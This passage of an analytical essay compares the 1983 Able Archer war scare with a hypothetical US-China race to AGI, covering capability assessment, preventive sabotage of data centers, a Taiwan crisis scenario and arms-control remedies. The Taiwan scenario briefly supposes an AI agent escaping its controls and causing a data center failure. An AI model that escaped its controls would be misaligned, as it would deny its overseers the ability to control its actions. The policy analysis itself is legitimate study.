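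Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a separate reason to doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Dominance might require a large lead in capability, and rivals could prevent one by stealing the leader's models, since AI companies cannot yet keep out the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. A Chinese government that expected to catch up by theft would have less reason to panic. But Katzke and Futerman point out that an American project secure enough to stop the thefts might tempt China to attack it.

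### What a rival can count

In 1983 each side could count the other's silos and launchers quite well, but the Soviets could not be sure how far a Pershing II would fly or what a U.S. president would do with it. Rendall and colleagues think AI is harder to judge because nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. Both sides might then expect to win a war against each other.

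Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to need data centers so large that satellites could easily spot them. Miles Brundage doubts that outside observation alone could show whether a data center's computers were doing civilian or military work. Both views could be right, since a Chinese satellite could find the building without revealing what the model inside can do. China would then be in roughly the position the Soviets would have been in if they could count missiles but knew nothing about their range, accuracy or targets. If developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites, which Katzke and Futerman admit is possible, China might not find them either.

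Kreps argues that states miscalculate when they are unsure of a rival's capabilities and intentions, so the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She thinks faster progress could make the world safer if governments could follow it through visible signs such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises and warn leaders how an opponent might interpret a move.

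The 1980s support Kreps's point about clarity better than her point about speed. Soviet alarm faded while the accurate American missiles entered service, but their slow arrival gave Moscow time to build missiles that were harder to destroy. If the United States had deployed the MX and the Trident D-5 in 1983, Soviet planners would have understood their situation more clearly, but it would have been much worse. Brundage also thinks that racing makes companies cut corners on safety, which is hard to reconcile with the openness Kreps wants. The two also disagree about how long the period of uncertainty will last. Writing in 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that computers would do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

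The Soviet computer model of relative power probably turned many of its designers' assumptions into a number, which is a reason for caution about the simulations. Kreps sees this risk and warns that governments might treat AGI's answers as neutral truth. She hopes rivals would use common methods and reach similar forecasts, but two governments that distrusted each other would probably argue about the inputs first.

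### Assuming the worst

Soviet officials did not all assume the worst. Andropov may have come close, but Gromyko doubted that the Americans would dare to strike, and the air commanders took precautions against an attack they probably thought unlikely. So this premise was true of some powerful people in Moscow, including Andropov, the most important of them.

Chinese public statements so far contain little evidence that officials read talk of AGI superiority as first-strike intent, and they may still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect. Soviet officers had no such reason for doubt, because they knew what a nuclear missile could do.

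But officials may not stay skeptical. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if one country's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating pace, and they suggest this may have begun in a small way, with AI doing much of the programming for new AI. Leaders who had ignored the subject for years would then have to form a view quickly, whereas Soviet planners had decades to think about missiles.

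Even leaders who took AGI seriously might not fear an American lead. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans get there first, copy the results, and then use the technology more effectively. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory, whereas nobody in Moscow had reason to doubt that the Pentagon controlled the Pershing IIs. Doubts about Washington's control would make an American first strike seem less likely and an accident more likely, which fits the worries that Chinese officials have expressed.

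Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict with the leader. The game is some evidence that people who accept Katzke and Futerman's assumptions will naturally reason as they do. But its players had agreed to take superintelligence seriously, and real officials may not take it seriously.

### From fear to dangerous steps

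In November 1983 the main danger was a pre-emptive strike by a commander who thought an attack was coming. Katzke and Futerman worry about a preventive strike on data centers or chip factories.

The Soviet record on preventive attack is fairly reassuring. Many Soviet officials expected the balance to worsen for them by the end of the decade, yet they did not attack the missile bases in West Germany before the Pershings arrived. They protested, built countermeasures and eventually negotiated. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite a working paper on the subject by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation. Burdette and Mueller also wrote an article with two colleagues titled "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't."

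Their doubts are strongest about open war. Mueller's list of possible preventive attacks also includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, whose authors might hope to escape blame. Let q be the chance that the rival's finished system would lead to the attacker's defeat, s the chance that the attack stops it, and r the chance that the attack starts a major war. If defeat and war are equally bad, attacking makes sense only when

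q > r / s.

To use invented numbers, suppose a missile strike on data centers has a 50 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of starting a war. An attacker that considers war as bad as defeat would have to think defeat more than 60 percent likely before striking. If secret sabotage has a 25 percent chance of working and a 1 percent chance of starting a war, the threshold falls to 4 percent. Sabotage might only delay the project, but the comparison suggests that covert attacks are a more realistic worry than missile strikes. The Soviets had no similarly low-risk way to stop the Pershing II.

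Preventive war is still possible, though. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take that risk again if a rival were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as an example of what desperate leaders will do. He adds that the first country to build AGI might also attack, to keep its lead.

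### The two cases compared

| | Soviet Union and United States, 1983 | China and United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks of superiority or dominance | The president, the defense secretary and outside strategists | Company executives and writers in detail, officials in slogans |
| What exists | First Pershing IIs, MX in flight testing, SDI as a plan | Capable AI models, but no superintelligence |
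| What a rival can count | Silos, launchers and warheads, but not intentions | Large data centers, but not what the models in them can do |
| Time to react | About 10 minutes for a Pershing II, 30 for a missile from North America | Probably months or years while a system is in development |
| The rival's nuclear arsenal | About 6,400 Soviet warheads on land-based missiles alone | Smaller than the American arsenal, but growing |
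| Channels of contact | Ambassadors and private visitors | An AI dialogue, a planned incident channel and military talks |

The most reassuring difference is the longer time to react. A Soviet general who waited for proof of an attack might have been dead before he got it, so it made sense to arm aircraft on weak evidence. A Chinese general has no similar reason to go on alert because an American company has started building a data center. But the longer interval also leaves more time to plan sabotage.

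The size of the arsenals is less reassuring. An accurate American strike that destroyed 90 percent of 6,400 Soviet warheads would have left 640. The same strike on a country with 640 warheads would leave 64, and a shield that stopped 90 percent of those would let about six through. Six warheads would still be catastrophic for the United States, and Fearon points out that North Korea's small arsenal is enough to protect it from invasion. But a government that expected only about six to get through would be much more sensitive to any new American ability to find missiles.

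### A training run during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose Chinese ships are turning cargo vessels away from Taiwan and the US Navy is moving toward the island. That week, an American company begins the largest training run in history, the computation in which an AI model learns from data. The company scheduled the run a year earlier. A cabinet secretary praises it on television and says it will give the United States dominance no adversary can challenge. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so China and the United States are already confronting each other over an island that both their AI industries need.

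Chinese leaders might take the remark as a boast, as the Politburo hoped Reagan's statements were in early 1981. Their analysts would point out that the company wants investors and the secretary wants votes. Beijing would protest, perhaps mock the speech on state television, and keep watching American ships and aircraft. Unless the secretary meant it, the remark would then make little difference to the crisis.

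Chinese leaders might instead hear a plan for coercion, like the checkmate without war that Andropov described to Mielke. They would then expect Washington to use the finished system to dictate a settlement over Taiwan. China would have time to steal the model or speed up its own work, but its leaders would see the end of the training run as a deadline, and some officials would argue for settling the question by force before then. Andropov's fear of checkmate did not lead him to anything so drastic, but he was not already in a confrontation over territory his government claimed.

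Fearon would tell those officials not to hurry. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction won by the side willing to take the greater risk. A better AI model would not change how much Beijing cares about Taiwan, so China could still resist American demands after the run ended. This is good advice if China's nuclear forces can survive an attack, but officials who thought the new model would find China's submarines would not accept it.

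Finally, they might hear first-strike intent. Beijing would then send its mobile missiles out of their garrisons and its submarines to sea. As with the Soviet bombers, such an easy precaution can make sense even if the chance of attack is one in a thousand. American satellites would see the launchers move, and an American commander would have to decide, as Perroots did, whether to raise the readiness of his own forces. If he did, Beijing would see that as more evidence of first-strike intent.

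A data center failure during the training run could make this worse, because American officials would have to decide whether the cause was Chinese sabotage, an ordinary breakdown or an AI agent that had escaped its controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI is also shortening the time militaries take to make decisions, which leaves less time for a call between leaders.

A model that has only begun training cannot find a submarine, so a well-informed Chinese analyst would not take the start of a training run as a sign of an attack that week. But the Soviet air force armed its bombers during Able Archer even though the Pershing IIs had not yet arrived. The analyst would also have to consider what older American models already in military use could do.

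Whatever Chinese leaders believed, they might exaggerate their alarm in public to turn America's allies against its AI program, as Andropov did with the missiles. American analysts could then repeat the mistake of 1984 and dismiss real fear as propaganda.

### What the remedies of the 1980s would mean now

The simplest remedy is for leaders to choose their words more carefully. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential while it leads the race. He admits that the government has little influence over how people talk about AGI compared with companies that profit from grand predictions. Reagan could control his own speeches, but TASS still dismissed his conciliatory address of January 1984, and some Soviet precautions continued for months afterwards. Mueller expects foreign governments to believe actions over words when the two conflict, and to notice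 whatever fits their existing suspicions. An American president could easily adopt more careful language, but it would probably achieve little while Washington was tightening chip controls.

Private channels did more in the 1980s, mostly by informing Washington. Reagan learned from the British that Moscow might really be afraid. Today's AI dialogue could do the same openly if Chinese officials were willing to say which American capabilities worry them most. They may be unwilling, especially if their main worry is that American AI could find their submarines. The incident channel requires less candor. In the Taiwan example, Washington could use it to report that a data center had failed and ask whether China knew why, though a Chinese denial would be hard to check.

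Perroots, who would have moved Able Archer away from a Soviet holiday, might now advise companies not to announce large training runs during a crisis. Governments could also give notice of these runs and of the most dangerous tests, especially those in which AI agents practice breaking into computers. But notice may not prevent alarm. Foreign observers attended the Reforger exercise in the autumn of 1983, and the Soviet air force still went on alert a few weeks later.

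Disclosure can also put a country at a disadvantage. Katzke and Futerman describe a trade-off in arms control, in which inspectors who see enough to confirm a country's compliance may also see its military secrets. Kreps adds that the country that discloses first loses out if its rival does not follow. Brundage hopes that special hardware could confirm a few facts about an AI system without exposing the rest, but the technology still needs work.

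Limits on capability would reassure a rival most, as the 1987 treaty did when it removed the Pershing II, but they are also the hardest to agree on. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think arms control is ill-suited to AI because civilian and military systems look alike and countries use both everywhere. They propose instead that the leading governments and companies require recognizable markers on military systems. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence alone is more feasible than limits on AI in general, because a superintelligence project would stand out and no economy would yet depend on it.

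Katzke and Futerman also explain why imperfect inspections might be enough. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both refrain from racing and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that puts the chance of the other refraining at p should refrain itself when

10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above one in nine.

The result depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute a ranking they attribute to advocates of racing, in which racing alone is worth 4, restraint by both 3, a race between both 2, and being left behind 0. With those numbers a country should race whatever it expects the other to do, and no inspection would change that. An American official who talks of dominance gives Beijing reason to think that Washington ranks the outcomes this way. Beijing would then expect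 the United States to break any agreement it could break secretly.

Past offers of restraint have met the same suspicion. In the 1940s the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. According to a RAND study that Hatz summarizes, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. An American proposal to freeze AI development today, while American companies lead, would invite the same objection.

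Smaller offers might be easier to accept. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control, which they compare to the American decision during the Cold War to tell the Soviets about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each country would benefit if the other kept control of its AI, so the offer does not depend on trust in anyone's intentions. But it would not help convince China that the United States will not use a well-controlled AI against it.

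The United States could also respond calmly when China makes its nuclear forces harder to destroy. The Soviet Union's own mobile missiles and backup command system probably reassured Moscow more than anything Reagan said, and Fearon recommends robust retaliatory forces to address fears of an AI-enabled first strike. But many Americans would see new Chinese missiles as a threat in their own right. Some of the measures would also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for letting machines make launch decisions, and a country might find that option more attractive if it expected an attack to kill its leaders.
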